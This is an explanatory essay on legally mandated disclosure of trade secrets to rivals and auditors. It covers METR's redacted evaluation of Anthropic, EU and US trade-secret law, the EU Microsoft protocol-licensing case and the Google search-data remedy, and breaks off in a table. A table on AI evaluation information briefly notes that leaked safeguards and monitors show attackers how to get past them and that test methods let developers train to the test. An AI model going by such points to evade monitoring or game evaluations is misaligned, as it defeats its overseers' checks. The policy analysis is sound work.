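# Mandated disclosure of technical information to rivals and auditors: licensing, trade secrets and AI safety evaluation

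## What is disclosed, to whom, and what a licence does

Mandated disclosure of technical information means legally requiring a firm to give confidential knowledge to outsiders. In competition cases against dominant firms, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to document the protocols its servers use to exchange data, and a US court ordered Google to share search data. Legislatures have written similar duties into the rules for pesticides, cars, connected products and large online platforms. The outsiders are usually rivals, who want to build something with the information, or auditors, who check a firm's systems or conduct against a standard and report the result. In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers and AI companies began working out what auditors may see of AI models. In both the old cases and the new ones, firms often object that the information is a trade secret.

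In November 2026 the concern that disclosure could help rivals limited what the public could learn about Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, had spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that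 Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check.

Anthropic could negotiate the terms of METR's access because it had invited METR in. An auditor with a statutory right of access would be in a stronger position. If such an auditor asked for the transcripts of a company's safety tests, the full record of what the testers typed and what the model did, the company might reply that they are trade secrets. That claim may be wrong, and even if it is correct, it may not justify a refusal.

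### The legal tests for a trade secret

Most national laws on the subject share a root in Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement, the WTO treaty on intellectual property, which took effect in 1995. Information qualifies for protection if it meets three conditions:

- It is secret, in the sense that people in the circles that normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
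- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, repeats these conditions almost word for word. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 amended the definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Under the amended definition, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must draw independent economic value from being unknown to "another person who can obtain economic value" from it. That phrase replaced "the public" in the earlier definition.

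Secrecy does not have to be perfect. Prosecutors in criminal cases must show reasonable measures to keep the information secret, but they need not prove that nobody ever disclosed it, according to *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, guidance from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California.

The company can probably show that it kept the test transcripts secret and took reasonable steps to protect them, so the main dispute is whether they have value. A transcript containing the model's full reasoning on a hard task could be worth a good deal to a competitor, which could train its own model on it, while one in which the model refuses a dangerous request is of little use. Transcripts that are merely embarrassing are harder to protect under the American wording, because the value must lie in someone else's ability to profit from the information, and harm to the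 company's reputation does not obviously count. The European text is looser. Its recital 14 gives as an example of commercial value information whose disclosure would harm the holder's business or financial interests, which might include embarrassing transcripts. But the recital also calls for a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and a court could well find none in hiding a safety failure.

Firms can more easily claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" information than for general descriptions, since only the former lets a competitor copy them. LawAI makes this point in a commentary on the AI company xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires a high-level summary of training data. By the same reasoning, an auditor's published conclusion will seldom be a trade secret, even if the transcripts behind it are.

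### Why confidence keeps a secret alive and publication ends it

A firm can tell someone a trade secret without losing it. If twenty auditors sign confidentiality agreements and read the transcripts, the rest of the industry still does not know the contents, and the agreements are evidence that the firm took reasonable steps to keep the information secret.

If an auditor leaks a trade secret, the firm has a legal claim. Article 4(3) of the EU Trade Secrets Directive makes it unlawful to disclose a secret in breach of a duty not to disclose it, or to use a secret in breach of a duty to limit its use. American law recognises both duties. A third party can also be liable if they knew, or ought to have known, that the information came from a breach.

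Publication is different because nobody can undo it. Once the information is in the public domain, it no longer meets the first condition of the test, and under recital 27 of the directive a court should not enforce an order against someone who had no part in making it public. The firm can still sue the auditor who leaked the secret, but it cannot stop a competitor who learned it after publication, and damages from a small nonprofit would hardly make up for that.

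### When another law requires disclosure

Under Article 3(2) of the EU directive, acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. Article 1(2) also preserves rules that make firms disclose secrets, for reasons of public interest, to the public or to administrative and judicial authorities. A private auditor is neither the public nor an authority and so has to rely on Article 3(2), but recital 18 mentions statutory audits by name. Under the same recital, lawful access does not release the recipient from any duty of confidentiality that the law imposes. So where a statute gives the auditor a right to the transcripts, their status as trade secrets is a reason for the auditor to keep them confidential, but the firm can withhold them on that ground only if the statute itself contains an exception for trade secrets, as some do.

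The American provisions are more scattered. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, reproduces the text of the chapter. Section 1833 exempts any otherwise lawful activity by federal, state and local government. It also gives immunity to individuals who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to an official or an attorney, or who file the secret in court under seal. Under section 1835, a firm does not waive its protection by giving information to the government or the court in connection with a trade-secret prosecution. Neither section mentions private auditors. The definition of "improper means" excludes any "lawful means of acquisition", which would presumably cover an auditor acting under a statute, but the statute would still have to settle what the auditor may publish.

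A company that gives a trade secret to the government runs the risk that the government will disclose it. A separate federal statute makes it a crime for federal staff to disclose trade secrets, but Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* warns the law firm's clients that the offence covers only disclosures "not authorized by law". A later statute can therefore permit disclosure.

Scholars disagree about whether trade-secret law needs new exceptions. Kilic (2024), in *Into Uncharted Waters*, argues that the law overprotects source code, algorithms and training data, and calls for public-interest exceptions like those in other branches of intellectual property. She recounts that US negotiators tried and failed to have TRIPS recognise trade secrets as property, so Article 39 rests on unfair competition law instead. The classification matters because an owner of property may have a constitutional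 claim to compensation when the state forces disclosure. American courts worked out this question in cases about pesticide data. Keller and Aplin, in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, oppose special exceptions for transparency, which they expect to be uncertain, over-inclusive and ineffective. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, treat secrecy as a conditional limit, with a public authority mediating between the holder and whoever wants the information.

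Keller and Aplin seem to have the stronger argument on mandated disclosure in Europe. Other laws already take precedence over the directive, so the outcome depends largely on how well legislators draft those laws. Kilic's complaint is more persuasive where no statute compels disclosure and a firm can refuse.

### Three meanings of "licence"

People in this field use "licence" for three different things, which are easy to confuse because a single case can involve more than one.

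A **licence to use information** is permission from the holder, or from a court or statute in the holder's place, to do something with protected information that would otherwise be unlawful. Microsoft's server protocols and Google's search data are examples of information covered by such licences. Under the EU rules on Apple's interfaces and on connected products, a statute creates the right of access and contract terms set the conditions. Ordinary trade-secret law also contains a limited compulsory licence. In exceptional circumstances, where an injunction would be inequitable, an American court may let someone who misappropriated a secret keep using it for a reasonable royalty.

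An **auditor's licence** is a government's certificate that a person or body is fit to carry out audits. Several US bills would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private AI assessors that would need such a licence. Similarly, researchers must get a national regulator's approval before demanding data under the EU's Digital Services Act, and in the Google case rivals must be certified as "Qualified Competitors" before receiving data.

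A **product licence** is a government's permission to sell a product or run a business. The main example is pesticides, which a company may not sell in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency registers them. A later applicant may rely on an earlier applicant's safety tests if it pays for them, so to get its product licence it needs something close to a licence to use information. Under TRIPS, governments that demand undisclosed test data before approving new medicines or agricultural chemicals must protect the data against unfair commercial use.

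In their 2026 agreements with outside evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the evaluator and granted access by contract, without a government licence.

### What a rival needs and what an auditor needs

Trade-secret law separates the duty not to disclose information from the duty to limit its use, and rivals and auditors need relief from different duties. A rival needs relief from the limit on use so that it can put the information into a product, which it can usually do without telling anyone. An auditor, which has no product, needs to see the information and then needs enough relief from the duty not to disclose to report its conclusions and the main reasons for them.

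A rival earns money from the information, so it makes sense for the firm to ask for a royalty. An auditor earns nothing from it directly, so with a royalty the firm would be charging the auditor for inspecting it. Paying the auditor is awkward too, because an auditor that depends on fees from the firm has a reason to be lenient. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, as Chan and Huamani report, though the companies do supply access and tokens (credit for running their models).

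The risk of leaks differs as well. A rival receives the information directly, and the licence is meant to confine it to particular products and staff. An auditor could pass it to competitors indirectly, because its employees may later work for one, it may be inspecting several at once, and its report is meant for publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described two safeguards under discussion in October 2026: lab employees would watch the evaluators at work, and evaluators inside one lab could not work at another at the same time. However, staff may speak less freely to an auditor when a colleague is watching, and an evaluator confined to one company has nothing to compare it with.

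Rivals can detect incomplete disclosure more easily than auditors can, because a product built from an incomplete specification fails to work. An auditor may never notice that transcripts are missing, and readers of its report are even less able to tell.

### RAND terms

RAND stands for "reasonable and non-discriminatory". European texts often add "fair" to make FRAND, and lawyers use the two almost interchangeably. Terms are RAND if the price and conditions do not defeat the purpose of the access, and if recipients in the same position get the same terms.

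Whether a royalty is reasonable depends on what it is compared with. In a rule on copied chip layouts, TRIPS uses the royalty that would be payable "under a freely negotiated licence". That works between ordinary firms, but a dominant firm bargaining freely with a would-be competitor will want at least as much as it expects to lose from the competition, and at that price the competitor may have no reason to enter the market. For patents, TRIPS therefore allows authorities to consider the need to correct anti-competitive practices when they set the payment. The Commission and Microsoft fought for years over how to calculate a royalty on this basis.

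A licence's conditions matter as much as its price. A free licence that barred the recipient from making competing products would be inadequate in any case meant to open a market. The same clause would be harmless, and probably sensible, in an auditor's licence, but a clause letting the licensor veto the auditor's report could defeat the audit.

### What AI safety evaluators ask to see

AI safety evaluation information is whatever an outsider needs to judge an AI model's risks. To investigate incidents in which AI agents misbehave, METR wants to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar events, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Earlier, when METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company gave it an internal review of the report, some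 results of its monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR had also read five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version.

Much of this could qualify as a trade secret. Mondaq's *Trade secrets in the AI era* lists model weights, architectures, training protocols, safety guardrails and evaluation frameworks among the assets best suited to that protection. But firms object to disclosure on security grounds as well as commercial ones. A duty of confidence or a payment can often meet a commercial objection, which concerns competitors. A security objection concerns anyone who might misuse the information, so payment does not resolve it, and a duty of confidence helps only if the auditor can keep hackers out. Four US bills on developers' safety and security protocols, which Lawfare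 examined, allow redactions on both grounds. Developers may redact trade secrets and, separately, material whose disclosure would endanger public safety, national security or cybersecurity.

| Information | Objection | What a leak could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Both | Give a rival the product for nothing; let anyone remove the safeguards |
| Architecture and training methods | Commercial | Save a rival years of research |
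| Training data and training records | Commercial | Show a rival what to collect and how to use it |
| Test methods | Both | Let developers train to the test; spread expert questions about weapons or hacking |
| Test results, including scores for unreleased models | Commercial | Reveal progress and release plans |
| Transcripts | Both | Give a rival reasoning to train on; expose working attacks or dangerous instructions |
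| Safeguards, such as filters and monitors | Both | Show attackers how to get past them; let a rival copy them |
| Incident records | Security hazard | Point attackers to flaws the firm has not yet fixed |
| Records of internal use | Commercial, though Anthropic argues both | Show others how to speed up their own research |

Companies guard architecture more openly than any other item. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* calls it one of OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that Anthropic withholds it even from METR staff who have access much like an employee's. An auditor can learn a lot without it, since many tests require only querying the model.

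The last row of the table is the contested one. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Regulators in the Microsoft case ordered disclosure to help competitors, but an AI company can argue that helping competitors is dangerous. The argument may be right, but it also serves the company's commercial interests, and an outsider who cannot see the redacted passages cannot tell how much of the redaction is due to safety and how much to commercial interest. The danger of giving other developers a roadmap is a reason to keep it out of a published report, but a much weaker reason to keep it from an auditor bound by confidentiality.

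## Microsoft in Europe: licensing server protocols to rivals

In September 1998 a vice-president of Sun Microsystems, a California company that made servers and operating systems, wrote to Microsoft asking for technical information so that Solaris, Sun's operating system, could work with Windows networks as fully as Microsoft's servers did. A Microsoft vice-president answered three weeks later that developers could already find the information in a subscription product, and suggested that Sun send people to a conference in Denver. Both letters appear in *Microsoft Corp. v Commission of the European Communities* (2007), the Court of First Instance judgment that upheld most of the case against Microsoft. In December 1998 Sun complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, and the dispute lasted until June 2012.

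### What a protocol specification contains

A work group server lets people in an office share files and printers, and it checks who may use what. The Commission defined a protocol as a set of rules by which copies of Windows on different computers in a work group network connect and interact. For example, when an employee logs in, the PC and the server exchange messages in a fixed format to confirm the password and determine which folders the employee may open. In Windows 2000, many of these exchanges depended on Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of a network's users and resources, and servers had to keep their copies of the directory synchronized. A rival's server that got some of the messages wrong might still print documents, but it could not serve as a "domain controller", the machine that administers users.

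Microsoft had more than 90% of the market for PC operating systems, so a server that worked badly with Windows had few potential buyers. In his reply to Sun, the Microsoft vice-president pointed to LDAP, a public standard for querying directories, though he conceded that the available methods offered "varying levels of functionality". The European Commission's official summary of the case, *Commission Decision of 24 May 2004* (2007; the title misdates the decision by two months), records that Sun and the rest of the industry had previously obtained the equivalent information for earlier versions of Microsoft's software through a licence to AT&T.

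The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24.03.2004 relating to a proceeding under Article 82* (2004) ordered Microsoft to disclose specifications, not source code, which is the text that its programmers write. The decision distinguishes a specification, which describes what a piece of software must achieve, from an implementation, which is the code that runs on the computer. A specification for logging in would give the order and format of the messages and the correct reply to each, but it would not reveal how Microsoft's program searches the directory quickly. Rivals would still have to write their own software, and the Commission said it had no intention of letting anyone copy Windows.

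Source code would have given rivals more than they needed. They also needed to know which details other machines rely on and which Microsoft could change without affecting those machines, and a programmer cannot tell this from reading the code. When Microsoft later offered licensees a licence to study its source code, the Commission found the offer of limited use for this reason.

### What Article 5 required

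On 24 March 2004 the Commission decided that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by refusing to supply the information. It imposed a fine of €497 million, which also covered a separate abuse, the bundling of Windows Media Player with Windows. The remedy for the refusal was in Article 5 of the decision, which the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10.11.2005 imposing a periodic penalty payment* (2005) quotes in full. Microsoft had to:

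- make complete and accurate specifications available within 120 days, and allow their use on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms;
- keep the specifications up to date, publishing changes to licensees as soon as it had a working and stable version in its own products;
- set up an evaluation mechanism, so that firms could find out what they would be getting before they took a licence;
- tell the Commission within 60 days, in detail, how it planned to do all this.

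Any firm interested in developing and selling a work group server operating system could apply for a licence without first being certified. The licence covered use only in such products.

The evaluation mechanism dealt with an old difficulty in selling secrets. A buyer cannot judge a secret's value without seeing it, but may no longer need to pay after seeing it. Microsoft's first terms allowed a firm eight hours with the documentation and barred every engineer who took part from working on communications protocols for a year. A company would have lost the use of the engineers it needed to build a product just by looking. The Commission objected, and Microsoft replaced these terms with a three-day and a 30-day version. Sun, Oracle, Novell and IBM all used the three-day version in the autumn of 2005. A year later, Microsoft extended it to four days, but IBM still had time to check only a sample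 of what Microsoft described as its innovations.

The dispute over confidentiality lasted longer. Microsoft's licence barred recipients from publishing source code that would reveal its trade secrets. The clause applied equally to everyone, but it did not affect most companies, because they never publish their source code. It entirely shut out rivals that distributed Linux or Samba, a free program that lets other systems act as file and print servers for Windows PCs. Both come under a licence that requires anyone who distributes them to supply the source code too. In June 2005 Philip Lowe, the Commission's top competition official, wrote that if the court upheld Article 5, Microsoft would have to permit publication of code for any protocol that contained no new and inventive Microsoft technology. Microsoft challenged the letter in court that August, according to *Nothing New under the Sun?*,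 a commentary on the 2007 judgment by the law firm WilmerHale.

### The secrecy defence and the exceptional-circumstances test

Microsoft's main defence was that supplying the specifications and letting rivals use them would amount to licensing its intellectual property. The Commission declined to rule on what rights Microsoft held, because Microsoft had not yet written the specifications. It argued that even a valid right does not justify a refusal to supply in "exceptional circumstances", a phrase from earlier cases about dominant firms that refused to license.

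The leading cases concerned copyright. In *Magill* (1995), television broadcasters in Ireland and the United Kingdom published separate guides to their own programmes and refused to license the listings to a publisher who wanted to sell one weekly guide to all the channels. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that this was an abuse because nobody could make the guide without the listings, viewers wanted one but could not get it, and the broadcasters had no justification for keeping the market in weekly guides to themselves. *IMS Health* concerned a map that divided Germany into 1,860 zones for reporting sales of medicines. In April 2004, five weeks after the Commission's decision against Microsoft, the Court of Justice held in that case that refusing to license indispensable information is an abuse only if the refusal prevents a new product for which there is potential demand,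 lacks an objective justification, and would exclude all competition in the secondary market.

On a strict reading, Microsoft could argue that its refusal to license met neither the new-product condition nor the one about excluding competition. Its rivals wanted to sell server operating systems, which customers could already buy, and those rivals were still in the market. The Commission cautiously estimated Microsoft's market share at 60%, with Novell at 10% to 25% and Linux and UNIX vendors at 5% to 15% each.

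The Court of First Instance rejected both arguments on 17 September 2007. It held that a refusal could count as exceptional if it limited technical development to the detriment of consumers, so the Commission did not have to name a particular new product that Microsoft had blocked. The Commission also did not have to wait until the last competitor left the market. It only had to show that the refusal was likely to eliminate all effective competition, and the survival of rivals in niches did not disprove that.

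The Commission had argued that a trade secret deserves less protection than a patent or a copyright, because it exists only through its holder's decision to keep it secret. Without deciding the point, the court assumed in Microsoft's favour that the specifications were trade secrets and that trade secrets rank with other intellectual property, and it still found an abuse. It saw no reason to give secret technology more protection than patented technology, which an inventor has to disclose to the public. It also dismissed the claim that disclosure would destroy Microsoft's incentive to innovate, observing that companies in the industry normally disclose interoperability information and that Microsoft had done so itself until it was established in the server market.

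The judgment loosened the test in *IMS Health*. It is much easier to prove that better products might follow than to prove that people want a product that does not yet exist. Some commentators thought the courts later drew back. Competition Bulletin's *"Imprecise legal concepts" are no excuse* (2012) described the 2012 judgment on Microsoft's penalty as some comfort to owners of intellectual property, and Petit (2012), in *Microsoft Corp. contre Commission*, welcomed what he saw as a reversal on the rules of proof. Even in its 2007 form, though, the test protects most holders of trade secrets, because it applies only to dominant firms and only when others cannot compete without the information.

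### The monitoring trustee

The Commission did lose on supervision. Its 2004 decision had required Microsoft to propose a monitoring trustee, an expert independent of the company who would help the Commission check compliance. In October 2005 the Commission appointed Neil Barrett, a professor, from four candidates Microsoft had put forward. The decision let the trustee access Microsoft's documents, premises, employees and source code without going through the Commission, and required Microsoft to pay all the costs.

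The court annulled both the independent powers of access and the duty to pay. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the ruling, the Commission, as the authority responsible for enforcing competition law, could not delegate its powers of investigation to a third party or charge Microsoft for them. There was a practical case for such wide powers, because checking whether a specification is complete means comparing it with what the software does, and only Microsoft had the source code. Two weeks after the ruling, the Commission asked Microsoft for everything it had given Barrett and his team directly since his appointment.

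Barrett stayed on as an adviser who could give opinions, when the Commission asked, on whether the documentation was complete and the terms were reasonable. Microsoft later challenged the Commission's reliance on his reports and failed, according to the Law Gazette's case report, *Commission*. Under Microsoft's own contracts, a licensee who thought the price too high could also take the dispute to him. If he agreed, the licensee was entitled to an amended contract and a refund, and could enforce both in the High Court in London.

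In March 2009 the Commission decided it no longer needed a full-time trustee and would hire technical consultants when a question arose. It cited changes in Microsoft's behaviour and the greater scope for other companies to enforce their rights in national courts. That December, alongside a settlement about web browsers, Microsoft published an undertaking on interoperability that covered Office, Exchange and SharePoint as well as Windows. Microsoft offered warranties about the information, and developers could enforce these themselves. The Commission had no power to fine Microsoft simply for breaking the undertaking, because it was an informal commitment to the Commission. Most of the checking therefore passed to the developers who received the information, who had the skill and the motive to do it.

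### A reasonable price for a secret

Article 5 let Microsoft charge for the information, but the price could not include what the Commission called strategic value, the value that came from Microsoft's market power. Suppose that two Windows machines must exchange an arbitrary code word before they can communicate. The code word has no technical merit, but a rival would pay a great deal for it because it could not sell its server without it. Under the Commission's rule, the code word should cost almost nothing.

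The rule fits poorly with the idea of a trade secret, which by definition has commercial value because it is secret. Much of the value of interoperability information is strategic. Microsoft argued that trade secrets can be extremely valuable without being patentable. In its decision of February 2008, the European Commission did not deny this, but it held that commercial value was the wrong basis for pricing information that competitors could not do without. Microsoft could therefore require licensees to keep much of the material confidential, but it was entitled to charge almost nothing for it.

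The two sides had agreed on pricing principles in May 2005. A royalty was appropriate if it let a licensee implement the protocols in a commercially practicable way and reflected their value to the licensee, excluding their strategic value. To estimate that value, the trustee was to consider whether the protocols were Microsoft's own creations, whether they were innovative, and the market price of comparable technology. He was also to consider a cap equal to the extra income the licensee was likely to earn from the protocols, again excluding strategic value.

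#### The test of innovation

Microsoft counted 62 protocols. It said that 32 contained patented innovations and another 19 contained unpatented ones, and it conceded that the other 11 were not innovative on their own. It claimed 173 unpatented innovations across the whole set. For each of these innovations, it described the problem, the earlier solutions, and where it appeared in the documentation.

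Barrett's team reviewed the claims at the Commission's request, and TAEUS, a consultancy, separately examined 21 of them. They asked whether a technique was new and whether it would have been obvious to a skilled engineer. The Commission used these patent-law standards only as a convenient measure of innovation, and concluded that 166 of the 173 claims failed.

Many of the claims failed because the techniques already existed. Microsoft claimed as an innovation the automatic calculation of the most efficient route for copying directory data between servers, but it had used Kruskal's algorithm, a textbook method. It also claimed the ability to copy files on a schedule or immediately on command, which UNIX users could already do with standard tools. Barrett complained that Microsoft had listed "deleting a row from a database" as an innovation. Seven claims survived, including "file staging",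 part of the system for copying files between servers.

Microsoft's best objection was that the reviewers had assessed the parts of the protocols separately. Engineers often produce something valuable by combining familiar parts well, and a test applied to each part will miss it. Anthony Finkelstein, a professor who advised Microsoft, wrote that experienced engineers avoid wholly new technology unless they have no choice. The Commission cited this as proof that the protocols were the product of ordinary skill, which was somewhat hasty, because a combination can be inventive even if none of its parts are. But Barrett and TAEUS had also examined the combinations that Microsoft put forward and found them obvious, and Barrett said that he had repeatedly asked the company to explain why any given combination was innovative. Sun and IBM also found nothing new in what they saw, but their evidence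 deserves less weight because both were prospective licensees and wanted a low price.

#### What comparable technology cost

Microsoft's accountants, PricewaterhouseCoopers, searched for similar licences and kept 11. Several of these let the buyer put IBM's code directly into its own products, saving years of work that a buyer would still have to do with only a specification. Others came from the licensing programme Microsoft set up under its 2002 US antitrust judgment, where the standard royalty was 4% of revenue. The Commission refused to treat a price worked out under the supervision of US prosecutors as a market price. It pointed instead to protocols that companies gave away, including Sun's own system for sharing files over a network and several of Microsoft's.

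Microsoft replied that companies give protocols away to make their other products more attractive, a benefit it would not get from helping its competitors. This accurately described Microsoft's incentives in 2007. The Commission answered that Microsoft lacked the incentive only because it was dominant, and that the right comparison was with a firm that still needed others to adopt its technology. Because of Microsoft's dominance, the Commission also gave little weight to the licences some companies had signed at Microsoft's prices, since a firm may accept a bad price if the alternative is to lose its customers.

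### What a rival would have paid

Microsoft submitted 13 versions of its licences between May 2005 and May 2007, according to the General Court of the European Union's *Microsoft Corp. contre Commission européenne* (2012). (The General Court was formerly called the Court of First Instance.) A rival could license the protocol information, the patents Microsoft said the rival would need, or both. In August 2006 Microsoft proposed a formula that would have given it a quarter of the extra profit a licensee made from the protocols.

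The table shows what a rival would have owed on €100 million of annual revenue from products that use the protocols. Microsoft charged on revenue from those products, not on the company's total sales.

| Date of rates | Information only | Patents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2007 | 2.98%: €2.98 million a year | 3.80%: €3.8 million a year | 5.95%: €5.95 million a year |
| 21 May 2007, for sales in the European Economic Area | 0.5%: €500,000 a year | 0.7%: €700,000 a year | 1%: €1 million a year |
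| 22 October 2007 | €10,000, once | 0.4%: €400,000 a year | €10,000 once, plus €400,000 a year |

The cut in May was smaller than it looks, because it applied only to sales in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and Switzerland. A rival that made half its sales elsewhere would still have paid 2.98% on that half, and €1.74 million in all for the information. Microsoft also set a minimum charge of $3 per server and a maximum of $55.60. At the 0.5% rate, the minimum applied to any product priced below $600, so a company selling a $100 add-on would have paid 3%.

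In October the price of the information fell so far that almost any company could afford it, but the patents remained more expensive. Microsoft offered a choice between a royalty of 0.4% worldwide and a split rate of 0.25% in the European Economic Area and 3.87% elsewhere. The split rate was cheaper only for a company that made more than about 96% of its sales inside the area. The Commission never ruled on whether the earlier patent royalties were reasonable, and its 2008 decision dealt only with the unpatented information.

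### The penalties

The Commission enforced Article 5 with daily penalties. In November 2005 it threatened Microsoft with up to €2 million a day, saying that the documentation was incomplete and inaccurate and the price too high. In July 2006 it set a penalty of €280.5 million for the documentation, or €1.5 million a day for 187 days, and raised the maximum to €3 million a day. Microsoft challenged the penalty in court but withdrew the challenge in October 2007, a month after it lost the main case.

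On 27 February 2008 the Commission imposed a larger penalty for Microsoft's licence prices, €899 million for the 488 days from 21 June 2006 to 21 October 2007, or about €1.84 million a day. Microsoft had offered to backdate its May 2007 rates to 2004, but the Commission gave it no credit for this because a refund could not bring back companies that had seen the original price and given up.

Microsoft had a serious complaint about fairness, because it faced a penalty of nearly €2 million a day without being told which rates would comply. It had asked the Commission to name those rates in March 2007, and the Commission answered that setting prices was not its job. The General Court nevertheless upheld the penalty in June 2012. It held that the pricing principles allowed Microsoft to judge for itself whether its rates were reasonable, as Agence Europe's *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld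 but reduced* (2012) reported. Petit called the court's approach to daily penalties new and worrying, and its remarks on royalties baffling.

The court seems right, at least about the unpatented information. Microsoft had itself promised in May 2006 to charge only a nominal fee for any protocol that was not innovative. After that, the main uncertainty was which protocols were innovative, and Microsoft knew more about that than anyone. The complaint would have been stronger if the Commission had penalised the patent royalties too.

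The General Court of the European Union cut the penalty by €39 million, to €860 million. *El Tribunal General confirma, en esencia, la Decisión de la Comisión* (2012), the court's press release, attributed the cut to the Commission's decision to let Microsoft restrict open-source distribution until the 2007 judgment. The reduction was small because nothing suggested that the restriction alone would have had more than a marginal effect, according to the passage quoted by Courthouse News. Including the original fine, the case cost Microsoft about €1.64 billion.

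### Licences and competition

Few companies took a licence at the old prices. Quest Software signed in March 2007, and Xandros, ONStor and Juniper Networks had followed by May. The Commission found that none of them used the information to build a direct competitor to Microsoft's server system, and that no rival in that market had taken a licence to do so before 22 October 2007. Microsoft's share of the market reached 74% in 2005 and rose again in 2006 and 2007. The commentary *EU Court Holds the Antitrust Line Against Microsoft*, published when the 2007 judgment came out, expressed doubt that the ruling would curb the company's dominance.

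Rivals faced obstacles besides price. Barrett estimated that turning the specifications into a working product would take 300 engineers three years. A company that could afford that could probably also have paid the royalty, but it would have hesitated to start while the documentation was incomplete and the terms kept changing. The Commission calculated that Microsoft had benefited from non-compliance for two years and ten months, counting from December 2004, when the court refused to suspend the order. By the end of that period, office networks were settling on Active Directory. The EU's later Digital Markets Act is meant to avoid such delays by imposing interoperability duties on the largest platforms in advance.

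The clearest success was access for the open-source developers whom the early licences had shut out. In December 2007 a non-profit body paid the €10,000 on behalf of the Samba developers, who could then read the specifications and publish code based on them. Two months later, six days before the Commission announced the €899 million penalty, Microsoft voluntarily began publishing some 30,000 pages of protocol documentation on its website, free for anyone to read. These pages included much of what it had defended as a trade secret since 1998.

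Defenders of the case treat such results as vindication. In a June 2012 statement reproduced by MediaLaws, the Commission said its enforcement had brought to market "a range of innovative products" that would not otherwise have appeared. ECIS, an association of Microsoft's rivals, welcomed the judgment in *EU General Court reduces Commission fine on Microsoft by 4 per cent* (2012). Samba gives the Commission's claim some support. In December 2012 its developers released version 4.0, which could act as an Active Directory domain controller, much as Sun had wanted Solaris to do 14 years earlier. But one free product, released five years after the licence, is weak evidence that competition had recovered. The order gave rivals a way into the market only after most of their customers had chosen Microsoft.

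## United States v. Google: search data, qualified rivals and a technical committee

While the European Commission fought Microsoft over its server protocols, Microsoft was already licensing protocols in the United States under a 2002 antitrust judgment. Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, drew on that judgment in 2025 when deciding how to remedy Google's monopoly in search. He ordered Google to give competitors some of the data behind its search engine and set up a technical committee to help enforce the order.

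### The Microsoft judgment of 2002

The American case against Microsoft concerned different conduct from the European one. The courts found that Microsoft had protected its Windows monopoly by obstructing web browsers and Java, which let developers write programs that did not depend on Windows. The trial judge ordered a breakup. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set that order aside and told the trial court to reconsider how far Microsoft's misconduct explained its dominance.

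The 2002 judgment kept Microsoft intact but required it to disclose technical information, some of it to makers of competing server systems, even though withholding that information had played no part in the finding that Microsoft broke the law. The trial court thought server software might come to threaten Windows as browsers once had, and it did not want Microsoft's earlier conduct to hold back that competition too. The D.C. Circuit upheld the requirement in 2004, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) in the Google case. It also rejected an open-source remedy that would have given rivals a perpetual, royalty-free licence to Microsoft source code.

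The judgment in the Microsoft case also provided for a technical committee, but one that could not enforce anything by itself. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the power to enforce the decree ultimately "rests with the government". Judge Mehta quoted that line in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) and gave his own committee the same subordinate role, serving the Justice Department and the states that sued alongside it.

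Search data, unlike Microsoft's protocols, can reveal private information about users, such as their searches about illness, debt or divorce. Judge Mehta therefore had to protect Google's users as well as its trade secrets.

### What Google must share

In August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopolies in general search and in the text adverts that accompany search results. Google had paid browser makers, phone makers and wireless carriers some $26 billion a year for exclusive default placement. The extra queries from this placement gave Google more data, which improved its results and attracted more users. The judge found that Google could therefore "persistently widen the data moat" between itself and its rivals.

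The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which he signed on 5 December 2025, gives approved rivals four things.

| What a rival receives | Price | Timing | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index data: the address of each page in Google's web index, when Google first saw it and last crawled it, a spam score, a device flag and a marker for duplicates | Marginal cost | Within 30 days of approval, unless Google gets more time | No page contents or rankings |
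| User-side data: data from US users that Google used for two sets of models, GLUE and RankEmbed | Marginal cost | At least twice | Privacy safeguards first; no algorithms, ranking signals or post-trained language models |
| Google's search results, supplied live | No worse than any other customer's terms | Five-year licence | 40% of the rival's US queries in the first year, then less |
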